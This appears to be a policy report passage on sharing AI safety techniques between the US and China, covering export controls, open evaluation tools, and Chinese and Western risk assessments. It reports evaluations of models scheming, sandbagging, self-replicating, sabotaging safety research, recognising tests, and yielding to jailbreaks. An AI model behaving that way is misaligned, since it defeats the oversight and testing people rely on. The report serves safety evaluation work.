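RAND itself raises the first objection in the opposing case, which is that China has skilled researchers who will probably find most of the same techniques, so withholding them may only delay the discovery. RAND replies that a lead of even a few months could matter, particularly if AI progress speeds up. This is a reasonable answer about capabilities, but the delay also creates a safety risk. If a Chinese developer releases another open-weight model with safeguards as weak as K3's during those months, nobody can recall it, and people in the United States are exposed to its misuse like everyone else.

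The choice therefore depends on how much a technique would reduce a shared danger compared with how much it would help a rival compete, and a rule against all technical subjects leaves no room for that comparison. RAND's rule is better as a default for officials who cannot judge the technical details, or for techniques whose side effects nobody understands yet. Even in these cases, RAND argues that experts should meet now, because American cooperation on nuclear weapon locks went better with the Soviet Union, where there was a history of contact, than with China or Pakistan.

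### When safety encourages risk

A party that becomes safer may respond by taking more risk, an effect known as risk compensation. RAND compares it to giving a driver better seatbelts and brakes, which may encourage the driver to go faster. American officials feared that better control over launches would lead Pakistan to keep its nuclear weapons at higher readiness, leaving everyone in more danger.

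The effect can outweigh the benefit. Suppose an AI system fails seriously in 2 of every 1,000 uses, and a foreign technique reduces this to 1. If the owner keeps using the system 1,000 times a month, serious failures fall from two a month to one. If the improvement persuades the owner to use it 3,000 times a month, they rise to three. The result is worse still if the owner also moves the system from office work to a job where each failure does more harm, such as military targeting.

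There is little direct evidence of how often this happens with AI. Because the United States withheld the locks, the Pakistani case shows that people feared the effect, but not whether the fear was justified. The effect also depends on what currently holds the recipient back. A developer that would release its model anyway has little reason to change its plans when the model gets safer. But a safety improvement may let a company sell more if its customers don't yet trust its agents with internal files. The sender should ask which situation applies and worry more about techniques that make a system generally reliable than about tests that reveal where it fails.

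### A model of a leader and a laggard

So far the sender has asked for nothing in return. *The IAEA Solution*, a preliminary paper by Stafford and Trager (2022), studies a bargain in which the leader in a technology race shares some of its discoveries and the laggard stops racing. The idea comes from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which countries that give up nuclear weapons receive help with civilian nuclear power.

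Their model has two players whose knowledge differs by a gap, G. In each period, a player can give up 1 unit of payoff to do research, which may produce a discovery and may also cause an accident that harms both players. A discovery that both have is worth a/2 to each per period, while one that only the leader has is worth the full a to the leader. At some unknown level of knowledge, one player reaches "transformative AI" and wins the race. From then on, the winner benefits every period and the loser suffers a loss.

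Under the bargain, only the leader does research. Each time it makes a discovery, it gives the laggard one older discovery, so G stays the same. If either side cheats, the sharing stops and both race.

In the paper's numerical example, a is 0.9, and one player's research lowers each side's payoff by 0.25 per period through expected accidents. Winning adds 1 per period and losing subtracts 4. By staying out, the laggard saves 1.25 per period, made up of 1 in research spending and 0.25 in accidents. The leader saves only the 0.25. But each discovery the leader gives away lowers its payoff by 0.45 in every later period, because it has to split a benefit of 0.9. The leader will therefore share only if it fears losing the race as well as accidents.

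| Gap between the players | Would the leader keep the bargain? | Would the laggard? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | No, it has a good chance of overtaking | Race |
| 2 | Yes | Yes | Sharing |
| 3 or more | No, it expects to win anyway | Yes | Race |

Stafford and Trager call this the Goldilocks effect, because the gap must be neither too small nor too large. The effect depends on how much discoveries are worth before the final breakthrough. If they are worth little, a distant laggard gives up without any bargain, and if they are worth too much, no gap prevents a race. Higher stakes can make a bargain easier, because they give the leader more reason to fear a close rival.

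In the model, a leader can get its rival to stop racing by sharing knowledge but not by paying it money. A leader that pays will eventually be so far ahead that it has no reason to keep paying. The laggard can foresee this and refuses the deal. Sharing knowledge keeps the laggard close enough to resume the race, so the leader has a continuing reason to honour the bargain.

The model leaves out much that a safety adviser would need. It has only two players and no spending on safety, so it cannot represent a safety tool that is given away free. It also assumes that knowledge the leader has already tested carries no accident risk for the laggard, which rules out both misuse and risk compensation. An extension covers cases where the players cannot monitor each other perfectly, but the paper does not explain how to measure a unit of knowledge in practice. Nobody knows, for example, whether the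 few months by which Chinese open models trail closed ones on cyber tasks correspond to a gap of 1, 2 or 3 units. The model is best used as a warning that a leader may become unwilling to share as its lead grows.

### What American law allows

The main American export rules, the Export Administration Regulations, generally do not cover unclassified technology and software that is already public. The current *§ 734.7 Published*, from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, defines material as published when the public can obtain it without restrictions on passing it on. Examples include material in open libraries or available to anyone by subscription. Some encryption software is among the exceptions, but an ordinary safety paper or a freely downloadable testing tool should qualify.

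A neighbouring rule exempts technology that arises from fundamental research if the researchers intend to publish it. However, the exemption does not cover controlled technology released to them for the research, according to a note in the Code of Federal Regulations' *“Technology” or “software” that arises during, or results from, fundamental research* (2023). If an American laboratory sends unpublished code to a team in Beijing, the team's plan to publish a paper does not exempt that code.

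The distinction matters most for organisations on the Entity List, the US government's list of foreign organisations to which exports of controlled goods and technology need a licence. The Commerce Department added Z.ai in January 2025 and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a non-profit institute that also tests models, in March. The listing does not forbid Americans to talk to BAAI's scientists or send them a public paper, but unpublished code or technical advice may need a licence even if it could be sent to an unlisted Chinese institute without one.

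People often avoid exchanges that the law allows. After the United States listed the Chinese telecommunications company Huawei in 2019, the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers barred Huawei employees from reviewing papers for its journals. It lifted the ban within days, after the Commerce Department clarified the rules. A small safety group without export lawyers may decline to work with a listed partner at all.

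The sender also has to consider who might be listed next. In June 2026 the Commerce Department held off adding more than a hundred Chinese companies to the list, according to 深圳市商务发展促进中心's *贸易相关措施与法律服务周报* (2026), a trade bulletin from Shenzhen. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) delays until 10 January 2027 a rule that would extend the restrictions to certain affiliates of listed organisations. If the rule takes effect, the sender will have to check who owns a partner as well as whether the partner itself is listed.

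Work on technical standards has its own exemption, which grew out of the Huawei listing. American companies were unsure whether a technical comment at a meeting that Huawei attended was an export, and some held back. The Commerce Department authorised such exchanges with Huawei in 2020 and with other listed organisations in 2022. Current BIS rules address "standards-related activity" in the same section as patents. The exemption is for work on standards that the participants intend to publish, and it has technical limits. An American engineer can help write a public testing standard alongside a listed company, but the exemption may not cover helping the company fix its model afterwards.

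Access to unreleased models and to computing power is less secure. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person, including its own foreign employees, access to its Mythos or Fable models (Mayer Brown, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models*, 2026). Anthropic responded by disabling the models for everyone (Kahn, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, 2026). The department lifted the order on 30 June after the company added safeguards (Washington Examiner, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models*). Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) describes the order as an unprecedented use of export law that raised doubts about the government's authority. Even so, a similar order could suddenly end a foreign institute's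 plan to test an American model.

A shared research cluster, which Bucknall and colleagues consider, also became harder to build in November 2026. The Commerce Department now requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). Placing the cluster in a third country would not avoid the rule.

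### China's draft controls

Chinese developers that want to share safety work abroad face their own government's restrictions. Under the October 2026 draft, China would prohibit the export of some of the 23 listed AI technologies and require a licence for others. According to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), the prohibited group includes malware generation, the core technologies of large models trained on key sensitive national data, and those of agents that serve defence or critical infrastructure. Tools for finding software vulnerabilities would need a licence, so the draft could also affect defenders.

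央视新闻's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), an interview with a commerce ministry spokesperson, describes two parts of the open-source exemption. Technology that is already public, through an open-source release or an academic paper, would fall outside the controls. Technology that a company wants to release for the first time would still count as an export, but would qualify for an automatic licence, which the ministry says it would issue more or less on application. Automatic licences would also cover joint research that uses foreign resources, as well as work on international standards. These are the activities a safety exchange would most need. However, licences are for restricted technologies, so an automatic one would presumably not help with anything on the prohibited list.

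Public comments closed on 15 November, and the final list may differ. Until the final list takes effect, exporters of the listed technologies must register before exporting and decide for themselves whether a technology is listed. By 22 October, DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed the process for releasing models openly, according to *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026). This suggests that large developers can manage registration, but it may discourage university groups more.

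American and Chinese rules therefore both favour publication, which can conflict with safety. Publishing a dangerous document may free it from export controls, but it also makes the document available to everyone, including people neither government would license to receive it. A sender should decide whether something is safe to publish before asking whether publication would make it lawful to share.

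### Screening three items

An **evaluation harness** is software that presents tests to a model, gives it any tools it needs, and records and scores the results. Without the tests, it contains almost no information about weapons or national infrastructure. A developer could use it to improve a product, but so much similar software exists that one more program adds little. The more serious concern is for the recipient, because a foreign program running inside a laboratory could contain a backdoor. Publishing the source code lets the recipient inspect it and also brings the harness within the American exemption for published software. Before release, the sender should remove any bundled tests of dangerous skills and any unpublished elicitation techniques. The sender can then share the harness with anyone, as Britain does with its Inspect software.

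A set of hazardous biology questions measures whether a model could help someone make or spread a dangerous organism. The questions show which problems experts consider important, and the answers may solve them. A developer could also use the scores to train the capability the test is meant to detect. Even a well-meaning recipient may lose the file or be hacked, so checking the recipient's intentions does not remove the danger. Publishing the set would be the worst choice despite the legal advantages, and it would also spoil the test, since future models might be trained on the questions.

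The sender should keep the test's questions and answers private, but share the broad subjects covered, how specialists checked the difficulty, and what score should lead to stronger safeguards. The recipient's own biologists can then write their own questions. If the two sides need directly comparable results, they could run the original questions in a secure environment that hides them from the developer. Bucknall and colleagues cite early demonstrations that this is possible, but both governments would have to approve the arrangement.

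A method for training refusals teaches a model to decline dangerous requests while still answering ordinary ones. The general procedure reveals little sensitive information, and better refusals would also protect people outside the recipient's country. However, a developer could also use the method to train a model to refuse political questions, and RAND warns of a similar dual use for human feedback. Chinese developers already train models to do this, so the method might make censorship more precise but would not introduce it. Risk compensation is a concern if the method makes the developer confident enough to release a more capable open-weight model, since users can remove the refusals. The sender should therefore include a test of how easily users can remove them.

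The training examples need separate screening. The sender can share mild examples and the categories of dangerous request, but should withhold any request whose wording contains hazardous detail. The sender can also publish the procedure and the code, which Z.ai could then use like anyone else. An American laboratory that privately helped Z.ai apply the method to its models would probably be sharing unpublished technology and need a licence. If Z.ai's engineers get stuck, the laboratory could instead publish a fuller guide for everyone.

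## Releasing safety tools openly

A sender that has judged a safety tool safe to publish can put it online, where developers in any country can use it without a partner or an agreement. Publication also takes most tools outside American export controls, but the sender may never learn who used the tool or for what. Foreign developers, including Chinese ones that signed no international commitments, do use free tools. However, the clearest evidence is of organisations using them to measure models that were already public.

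### What can be released, and the work it saves

Published evaluation software spares developers from building their own test harnesses. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) released its evaluation program, Inspect, in May 2024. Much of the work it saves is in building secure sandboxes for AI agents. Apollo Research, a British group that tests models for deception, dropped its own software after a three-month trial because Inspect had "features which would take us months to build ourselves", according to UK AISI's *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook*. The playbook itself, which the institute published in 2026, explains the infrastructure around the tests, including how to contain risky experiments and host the largest open-weight models.

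Test sets save developers from writing their own questions, which in biology or hacking may require specialists they don't employ. WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy) tests knowledge relevant to weapons, and CyBench consists of hacking exercises. StrongREJECT tests models against 31 jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to answer requests it should refuse, and MASK measures honesty. UK AISI offers more than 200 ready-made tests for Inspect, including most of those that leading developers commonly report, so a newcomer can compare its model with theirs.

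Developers can use classifiers that recognise harmful content to filter a finished model's questions and answers, or to filter its training data. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can remove the first kind of filter. Filtering the training data takes out hazardous material before the model learns it, so users have no suppressed knowledge to restore. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) calls data filtering one of the most durable defences available, although a user can still give the model dangerous documents to work from. A good data filter is therefore probably the more useful tool to share with open-weight developers.

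Automated auditing tools use one AI model to test another, which saves people from writing and reading thousands of conversations. Petri, which Anthropic released in 2025, is an example. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) describes how the British institute built on Petri to test whether models would sabotage safety research while working as assistants in a simulated AI laboratory. Companies have also adopted Inspect, which a government released.

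Template safety frameworks save developers drafting work. METR, an American non-profit that evaluates models, wrote one from the point of view of an imaginary developer, with sample wording and blanks to fill in. The August 2025 version of the *Safety and Security Framework* (2025) draws mainly on the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Of the five kinds of tool, a template is the easiest for a developer to adopt without changing what it does.

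### How Shanghai AI Laboratory used Inspect

The best-documented foreign use of Inspect is in China. In July 2025 Shanghai AI Laboratory published a safety framework written with Concordia AI. The lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) then applied the framework to 18 models from American, French and Chinese developers.

In the framework, a red line marks an intolerable outcome, and a yellow line is an early warning that a model could contribute to one. Models that cross neither line are in the green zone, and developers can deploy them normally while continuing to monitor them. Yellow-zone models need stronger safeguards and controlled deployment. If a model reaches the red zone, its developer should suspend development or deployment until it has reduced the risk.

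To place the lines, the researchers describe the environment where the model is deployed, the source of the threat, and the abilities the harm requires. In one hacking test, the environment is an internet-connected computer stocked with security tools. The source is an attacker with some knowledge who wants to work faster, and the abilities include coding, reasoning, and security skills.

| Risk area | What the laboratory looked for | Result |
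|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | Solving hacking exercises and carrying out whole attacks | All models green |
| Biological and chemical risks | Fixing laboratory protocols, hazardous knowledge, failure to refuse | Yellow could not be ruled out for most |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Shifting the opinions of people or other models | Most yellow |
| Strategic deception and scheming | Lying under pressure, underperforming on purpose | Most green, some reasoning models yellow |
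| Uncontrolled AI research | Appearing to follow the developer's goals while pursuing others | All green |
| Self-replication | Copying itself to other machines without supervision | Most green, some reasoning models yellow |
| Collusion | Several agents committing fraud together | No zone assigned |

No model crossed a red line. The laboratory also found that newer models scored gradually worse on safety in cyber offence, persuasion and collusion.

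Inspect played a smaller part in this work than OpenCompass, a Chinese open-source program that was the laboratory's main platform and ran the general tests of coding, reasoning, mathematics, knowledge and instruction-following. According to the method section, the researchers used Inspect for two agent benchmarks: GAIA, which has 165 practical questions that call for tools such as a web browser, and USACO, which has 307 problems from an American programming contest. They used Inspect's built-in agent, capped each test at 75 messages and ran every attempt in its own sealed container.

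GAIA and USACO measure how capable a model is, not how dangerous it is. Their results count toward a capability score. When a risk area has its own capability tests, general benchmarks make up half of that score. The laboratory lists results for eleven general benchmarks, so the two it ran on Inspect make up about 9% of the score in those areas.

This is still unusually good evidence of influence, because the laboratory names the tool, credits the British institute and gives its settings. The laboratory would probably have produced the report without Inspect, since it had a domestic platform to extend. Inspect seems to have saved the laboratory the same work on sandboxes that it saved Apollo. The report could not have affected the original release of any of the 18 models, because the laboratory selected only models already available.

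### From a research report to a developer's framework

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) continued the laboratory's project, updating five of the seven areas and testing 13 newer models. For cyber offence, it expanded the test of autonomous attacks to 32 environments and used shorter hacking exercises from CyBench. The models solved easy and moderate exercises but failed those that needed long planning, and they rarely recovered from a first mistake.

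The new version also tested remedies, which the 2025 edition had largely left out. One training method reduced models' susceptibility to persuasion by up to 62% without harming their general abilities. Reminding agents to be safe gave only superficial protection against bad habits picked up from their own memories and tools. The work began partly with a British tool, and a developer in California could now use both results.

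In July 2026 the laboratory and Concordia AI issued version 2.0 of the framework. Its measures for yellow-zone models include identity checks on users and restrictions on an online service's inputs and outputs. Both fail once a developer publishes the weights. The November 2026 framework by Tse and colleagues, which Concordia AI wrote with Z.ai, adapts the zones to models with published weights.

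Its central argument is that an open-weight model should be classed as dangerous at a lower level of capability than a closed one. The developer has to assume that a well-resourced team will remove the safeguards and draw as much capability as it can from the weights. That team can then republish the altered model for people who could not have altered it themselves. Developers should therefore try to do the same to their own model before release. A green-zone model can be released in full, provided that altered versions would also be acceptable. For a yellow-zone model, the options include a staged release, access for vetted researchers, or an online service while the developer decides whether to release the weights. A red-zone model is not released.

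Z.ai's involvement matters because in July the Future of Life Institute was still criticising the company for having no published framework. The new document only partly addresses that criticism, because it recommends what open-weight developers in general should do but does not commit Z.ai to particular tests or limits for its next model. It also presents the staged release of GLM-5.3 as a good example and states that Z.ai published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. For this it cites Z.ai's own announcement of 14 August, made two weeks before the weights were due.

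The text shows clear foreign influence. Tse and colleagues cite UK AISI on managing open-weight risks, OpenAI on worst-case misuse, and Western research on filtering training data. Moonshot's decision to filter cyber data from Kimi K3.1 Pro has no such citation. The citations show that Z.ai's staff knew of foreign research, but they don't yet show that the staff train models differently because of it.

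### Other traces of uptake

Elon Musk's company xAI went further than Shanghai AI Laboratory in one respect, by using Inspect to test its own model for a dangerous skill. Future of Life Institute's *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) records that xAI ran Grok 4 through CyBench on Inspect, and also used WMDP and MASK. The institute found no description of biological, chemical or cyber tests for DeepSeek's R1, Z.ai's GLM-4.6 or Alibaba's Qwen3-Max. WMDP and CyBench were free to all three companies, so cost does not explain the gap.

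By August 2026 Z.ai was reporting scores on two public cyber tests, CyberGym and ExploitBench. However, Axios notes that Z.ai had specifically trained GLM-5.3 to find vulnerabilities, and the model's CyberGym score of 84.5% beat those of leading American models. A developer can report such a score to warn of a model's risks, to advertise its abilities, or both.

Open tests also let outsiders examine developers that have not invited them. Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, runs a risk monitor that covers 15 American and Chinese developers, largely using public tests such as WMDP, CyBench, StrongREJECT and MASK. Its first report, summarised in *10 key insights*, found that only 40% of models scored above 80 out of 100 on resisting jailbreaks, and that only the Claude and GPT families did so consistently. It also found open-weight models about as safe as closed ones overall, though worse on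 biological risks. Public tests thus let Concordia publish a comparison that puts pressure on developers in both countries without having to write most of the tests itself.

DeepSeek is the most surprising user of these tools, because it signed nothing in Seoul. The safety report published with the *Nature* version of *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) includes results on six public safety benchmarks, among them HarmBench and a collection of attacks gathered by Anthropic. DeepSeek took four sets of scores from HELM, a testing platform at Stanford University, and ran the other two benchmarks itself. The six benchmarks cover topics such as hate speech, fraud and self-harm more than expert help with weapons, which is consistent with the gap that the Future of Life Institute found.

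DeepSeek also wrote 1,120 questions, half in Chinese and half in English, and combined them with jailbreaks from a collection of 2,232. GPT-4o, an American model, graded the answers. The table gives the percentages of unsafe answers and of refusals.

| System | Unsafe, ordinary questions | Refused, ordinary questions | Unsafe, with jailbreaks | Refused, with jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 alone | 25.2 | 5.6 | 85.9 | 1.9 |
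| DeepSeek-R1 with filter | 8.5 | 27.3 | 4.3 | 87.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10.7 | 3.6 | 26.2 | 21.9 |
| OpenAI o1 | 9.0 | 50.4 | 12.1 | 79.8 |

In the filter's first stage, a list of keywords flags suspicious conversations. In the second, another DeepSeek model checks each flagged conversation against eleven written standards. Nearly all of R1's safety under attack came from this filter, which is not included with the weights. DeepSeek published the full instructions for the second stage and advised anyone offering a service based on R1 to build something similar. A foreign company could do so cheaply, but it would want to read the standards first, because one of them requires answers to comply with local policies as well as laws.

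Chinese safety data has reached Western developers too. In 2024 the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle used BeaverTails, a Peking University collection of harmful and harmless answers, as one of the tests for its filter, WildGuard. Use by researchers is a weaker sign of adoption than a commercial developer relying on the data to protect a product.

### Free screening for DNA orders

Biotechnology has a close parallel. Two non-profits offer free software that companies making DNA to order can use to check each request against sequences from dangerous organisms. Like AI testers, both non-profits have to deal with the risk that a detailed list of hazards can help people who intend harm.

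SecureDNA, a Swiss foundation, keeps its list of hazardous sequences on its own servers. The DNA company sends an encrypted query, so the foundation does not see the customer's order and the company does not see the list. The system checks fragments as short as 30 base pairs, the units of DNA length. Researchers in China, the United States and Europe jointly developed it. The Common Mechanism, from the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS) in Geneva, is open-source software that a company runs on its own computers, so customers' orders stay within the company. Users can inspect how it reaches its decisions, but it can use only reference data that its makers are willing to distribute.

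In 2024 SecureDNA's developers described running their system on 67 million base pairs of DNA made by companies in the United States, Europe and China. This is good evidence that the system is used across borders, but its coverage is unknown without a figure for all the DNA ordered. The usual estimate that about 80% of the world's gene-synthesis capacity is subject to screening refers to members of an industry consortium, who may use any software, so it does not measure uptake of either free tool.

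An AI test too dangerous to publish could work the way SecureDNA does, with the questions kept on a protected server and only the software that connects to it made public. The weakness is that a foreign laboratory must trust that the server will stay available, whereas nobody can take back a program the laboratory has already downloaded.

### Making a release usable

An open safety tool first needs a licence that lets companies change it and build it into their own systems without asking permission. METR put its template in the public domain, the most permissive option.

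Documentation should be in the user's language. An earlier edition of METR's *Safety and Security Framework* came in French and Simplified Chinese as well as English. Test questions need more care than manuals, because a literal translation may miss how people in another country would phrase a dangerous request. DeepSeek wrote its test questions in Chinese, then translated them into English and later into 50 languages in all, with people helping to correct the machine translations. Anyone releasing a tool for Chinese users could ask Chinese researchers to write some of the questions from the start.

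The tool also has to run on the models and machines that the user has. Many tests need a second model, often an American one, as a grader. DeepSeek reported that OpenAI's o1 was hard to access from mainland China, so it relied on OpenAI's published figures for general benchmarks. A tool should therefore accept a grader that users can download. It should also include a check on the grader's quality, since DeepSeek got unreliable HarmBench results from a small open model and switched to GPT-4o. Even the British and American government testers of Kimi K3 ran only a selection of their tests because of how they had to host the model, according to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*.

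Poorer users may have the software but lack the computers to run it. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) studied twelve African evaluation projects. Groups that designed their own tests but did not control the computers, data and model access they depended on never achieved more than partial independence. The paper also rates cloud credits below grants, because a provider can withdraw credits. A funder who wants testers in Nairobi to use Inspect should also pay for computing time, and keep paying long enough for them to repeat the test on the next model.

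Finally, an open tool needs someone to answer questions, fix faults and accept improvements. Inspect has had more than 240 contributors. METR has built its own testing platform on Inspect and contributes code back, which gives METR a reason to keep Inspect working. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), an assessment of national capacities, gives its top rating only to countries that maintain their safety tests and whose tests are used abroad. A maintainer can also ask users to state which version they ran, which takes one line of text and provides the kind of record needed for attribution.

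### How open releases fail

Download counts are poor evidence that developers use a tool. Many people who download a tool never use it, and the counts include students, automated systems and curious engineers. A mention in a developer's method section is better evidence than thousands of downloads. Similar published documents are also poor evidence. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers with published policies, but any of them could have written its policy without opening METR's template. The spread of the idea is easier to trace than the use of the template. METR introduced this type of policy in 2023, and developers on three continents have since adopted it.

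Test questions also leak into training data. DeepSeek tried to remove them from R1's training data but acknowledged that variants might remain on websites it had used. It also tested R1 on a mathematics contest held after its training. R1 solved 75% of the problems, compared with 79.8% on the previous year's contest, so memorization probably explains little of its score. Safety tests need the same check, because a developer can raise its model's score by training it to refuse the published questions, and the model may still answer dangerous questions worded differently. The publisher can hold back a second set of questions and see whether models do worse on it.

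A model may also behave well because it recognises that it is being tested. In UK AISI's study of sabotage, models asked to tell test transcripts from real use did little better than guessing. But Tse and colleagues warn that frontier models increasingly notice the difference, and a widely published tool may become easier to recognise as examples of it spread online.

Testing fails most seriously when nobody acts on the results. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 and received its Stanford scores in April, too late for them to affect the release. Moonshot released Kimi K3 despite the British and American findings. In December 2025, the Future of Life Institute found that xAI's framework had numerical thresholds but did not specify how crossing one would lead to safeguards. xAI had run free foreign tools and reported the results, but it still received an F the following summer.

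Test results can even make a release easier to justify. In *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the American developer Reflection concluded that its open-weight model Beam would not give attackers a decisive new advantage, partly because comparable models were already available. Beam was better at hacking than any other Western open model but worse than the leading open models, which must therefore be non-Western. This reasoning is sound for a single release, but if every developer follows it, each new model becomes part of the baseline for the next. Tse and colleagues caution that small increases in risk can add up.

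Reflection plans to publish the safety tests it used on Beam, which check the model by itself, with web search, and under instructions meant to make it break the rules. It ran them at several stages of training, early enough to catch a safeguard that had weakened. Publishers of other tools could encourage the same practice by including a schedule for testing during development, a suggested threshold, and a default response if the model crosses it, such as withholding the weights until it passes a new test.

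## Testing together and publishing results

A testing schedule supplied with a tool helps only if developers follow it, and outsiders can rarely tell whether they do. SemiAnalysis, an American research firm, reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and September 2026. It found a published safety result for only 31, and only nine had one by launch, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). The companies may have tested many more in private, and without a similar count for American or European developers, it is unclear whether Chinese ones disclose less. Because so few results are published, outsiders run their own tests.

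### What developers have to agree to

In a joint exercise, testers from several countries run the same tests on the same models and compare results. A single institute can also test a foreign developer's public model. Testers can do either without the developer's consent, because they can download open weights or pay for access. However, a developer that has made no commitments can easily ignore the results. Testers learn more when the developer cooperates, since it can let them try an unreleased version, switch off its filters or explain how a safeguard works.

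When domestic testers borrow foreign methods, a developer deals only with people from its own country. Shanghai AI Laboratory's risk reports, including the one by Liu and colleagues, are an example. Domestic testers can reach a Chinese company's engineers more easily than a British institute can, and they don't need a foreign government's permission to share what they find. They may also choose questions that matter more to their own government than to people abroad.

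DeepSeek went further in 2026 by commissioning Concordia AI to test its V4 Pro model and publish the results. According to Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), the consultancy designed the tests, ran them and interpreted the results. DeepSeek could not revise or veto the findings, and the two sides agreed in advance on a fee that did not depend on the outcome. This removes the most obvious incentive to flatter a client, though a consultancy may still hope for repeat business. DeepSeek had not answered the AI Safety Index's survey, so it was apparently more willing to be judged by a Beijing consultancy on agreed terms than by an American non-profit.

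### Joint exercises by the safety institutes

The main forum for joint testing is a network of government bodies from Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. China is not a member. The network first met in San Francisco in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, and in December 2025 it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

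The network's first three exercises covered progressively harder things to measure:

| Date | Models | What the institutes tested |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Meta's Llama 3.1 405B | General knowledge, ability in several languages, and whether answers stayed faithful to a supplied text |
| Early 2025 | Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2 27B | Whether safeguards held in ten languages, including Farsi, Kiswahili, Mandarin and Telugu |
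| Mid-2025 | A mix of open and closed models | Whether agents leaked sensitive information, helped with fraud or could carry out cyber attacks |

All three exercises were mainly about method. In the language exercise, the strength of the safeguards varied with the language and the type of harm. The reliability of the AI models that graded the answers varied in the same way, so people still had to check the grades. In the agent exercise, the participants focused more on what goes wrong when institutes run such tests than on how the models scored.

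The institutes learned to translate, run and grade tests more consistently, but the exercises did not require Meta, Mistral or Google to fix anything, so they are weak evidence that joint testing changes what developers do. The exercises help developers indirectly, because an institute that knows its automatic grader makes mistakes in Telugu is less likely to send a company a false complaint about its Telugu safeguards.

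China's absence limits what the network can do about Chinese models. In November 2025, an expert committee of the World Internet Conference, a forum organised by China's internet regulator, noted that only a few countries took part in cross-border testing of frontier models. The committee's report, led by Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge, proposed shared tests and testing platforms under the United Nations, according to the newsletter AI Safety in China. A UN scheme would include China, but so many governments would probably take longer to agree on a test and would be less willing to share dangerous questions.

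### What the Concordia monitor found

Concordia AI's risk monitor already compares Chinese and American models without any agreement between governments. It covers cyber offence, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control. Each model gets a capability score for what it could help someone do and a safety score for how well it refuses or behaves. The risk index combines the two scores, so a more capable model can rate as riskier even if its safeguards are no weaker.

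The first report, in late 2025, found that the highest risk index on record had risen over the previous year by 31% for cyber offence, 38% for biology, 17% for chemistry and 50% for loss of control. Growing capability seems to explain much of this. The best score on the CyBench hacking exercises rose from 25 to 40 in a year. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, scored far higher on capability than other models but about the same on safety.

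OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude models stayed at low risk throughout. Risk from DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen and MiniMax models rose early, then fell in cyber offence, biology and chemistry. Loss-of-control risk rose sharply for xAI's Grok, as did biology risk for Tencent's Hunyuan. The monitor cannot have caused the declines in the Chinese models' risk, because they happened before its first report. Those companies had some other reason to improve their safeguards, such as domestic regulation or customers' demands.

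The choice of test also greatly affected refusal rates. On one set of harmful biology questions, 40% of models refused more than four-fifths of the requests. On another set, only 15% did, and 35% refused less than one-fifth. A developer could accurately report the first result while a critic accurately reported the second.

In May 2026 Concordia found that safeguards against misuse were improving but safety against loss of control had stagnated, according to its own publication, AI Safety in China. Concordia launched a second version of the platform in July. The August update found that risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. The new version may score models differently, so this rise may not be comparable with the 2025 percentages unless Concordia rescored the older models. The May result is more useful for judging influence, since it suggests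 that developers find it easier to train refusals than to control how an agent behaves over a long task.

### Anonymous grades from CAICT

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under China's industry ministry, has more direct access to Chinese companies. It launched a safety benchmark in April 2024 and works with an industry alliance to get developers to take part. In July 2025 it tested 15 open-source models for writing code: nine from Alibaba, four from Z.ai and two from DeepSeek. It rated the risk of one model as controllable, three as low, nine as medium and two as high.

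The medium ratings seem mild compared with the detailed results, which AI Safety in China summarises. People without expertise obtained working attack code in 32.7% of attempts by describing a program and asking for the code. In 9.5% of cases, the code could do real harm without any changes. The models refused fewer than 40% of the more advanced attempts to bypass their safeguards. When asked to rewrite existing code for a malicious purpose, they resisted 53.7% of the time.

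CAICT anonymised most of the results in its November 2025 report, according to *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, an issue of political scientist Jeff Ding's ChinAI newsletter. For example, CAICT disclosed that a Chinese reasoning model's rate of harmful answers rose by 200% under attack, but did not name the model. Anonymity makes testing easier for companies to accept, and those that receive their own results can still act on them. But customers cannot tell which model to avoid, and outsiders cannot retest the weak model to see whether its developer fixed it.

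In 2026 CAICT invited companies to register for tests in June and July, after which it would issue certificates and publicise results. The programme covers coding models, development platforms, smartphones and AI agents, among other things. Companies have a reason to take part because they can show a certificate to customers. However, a company that expects to do badly can choose not to register, so readers would learn little about the least careful firms from a list of successful ones.

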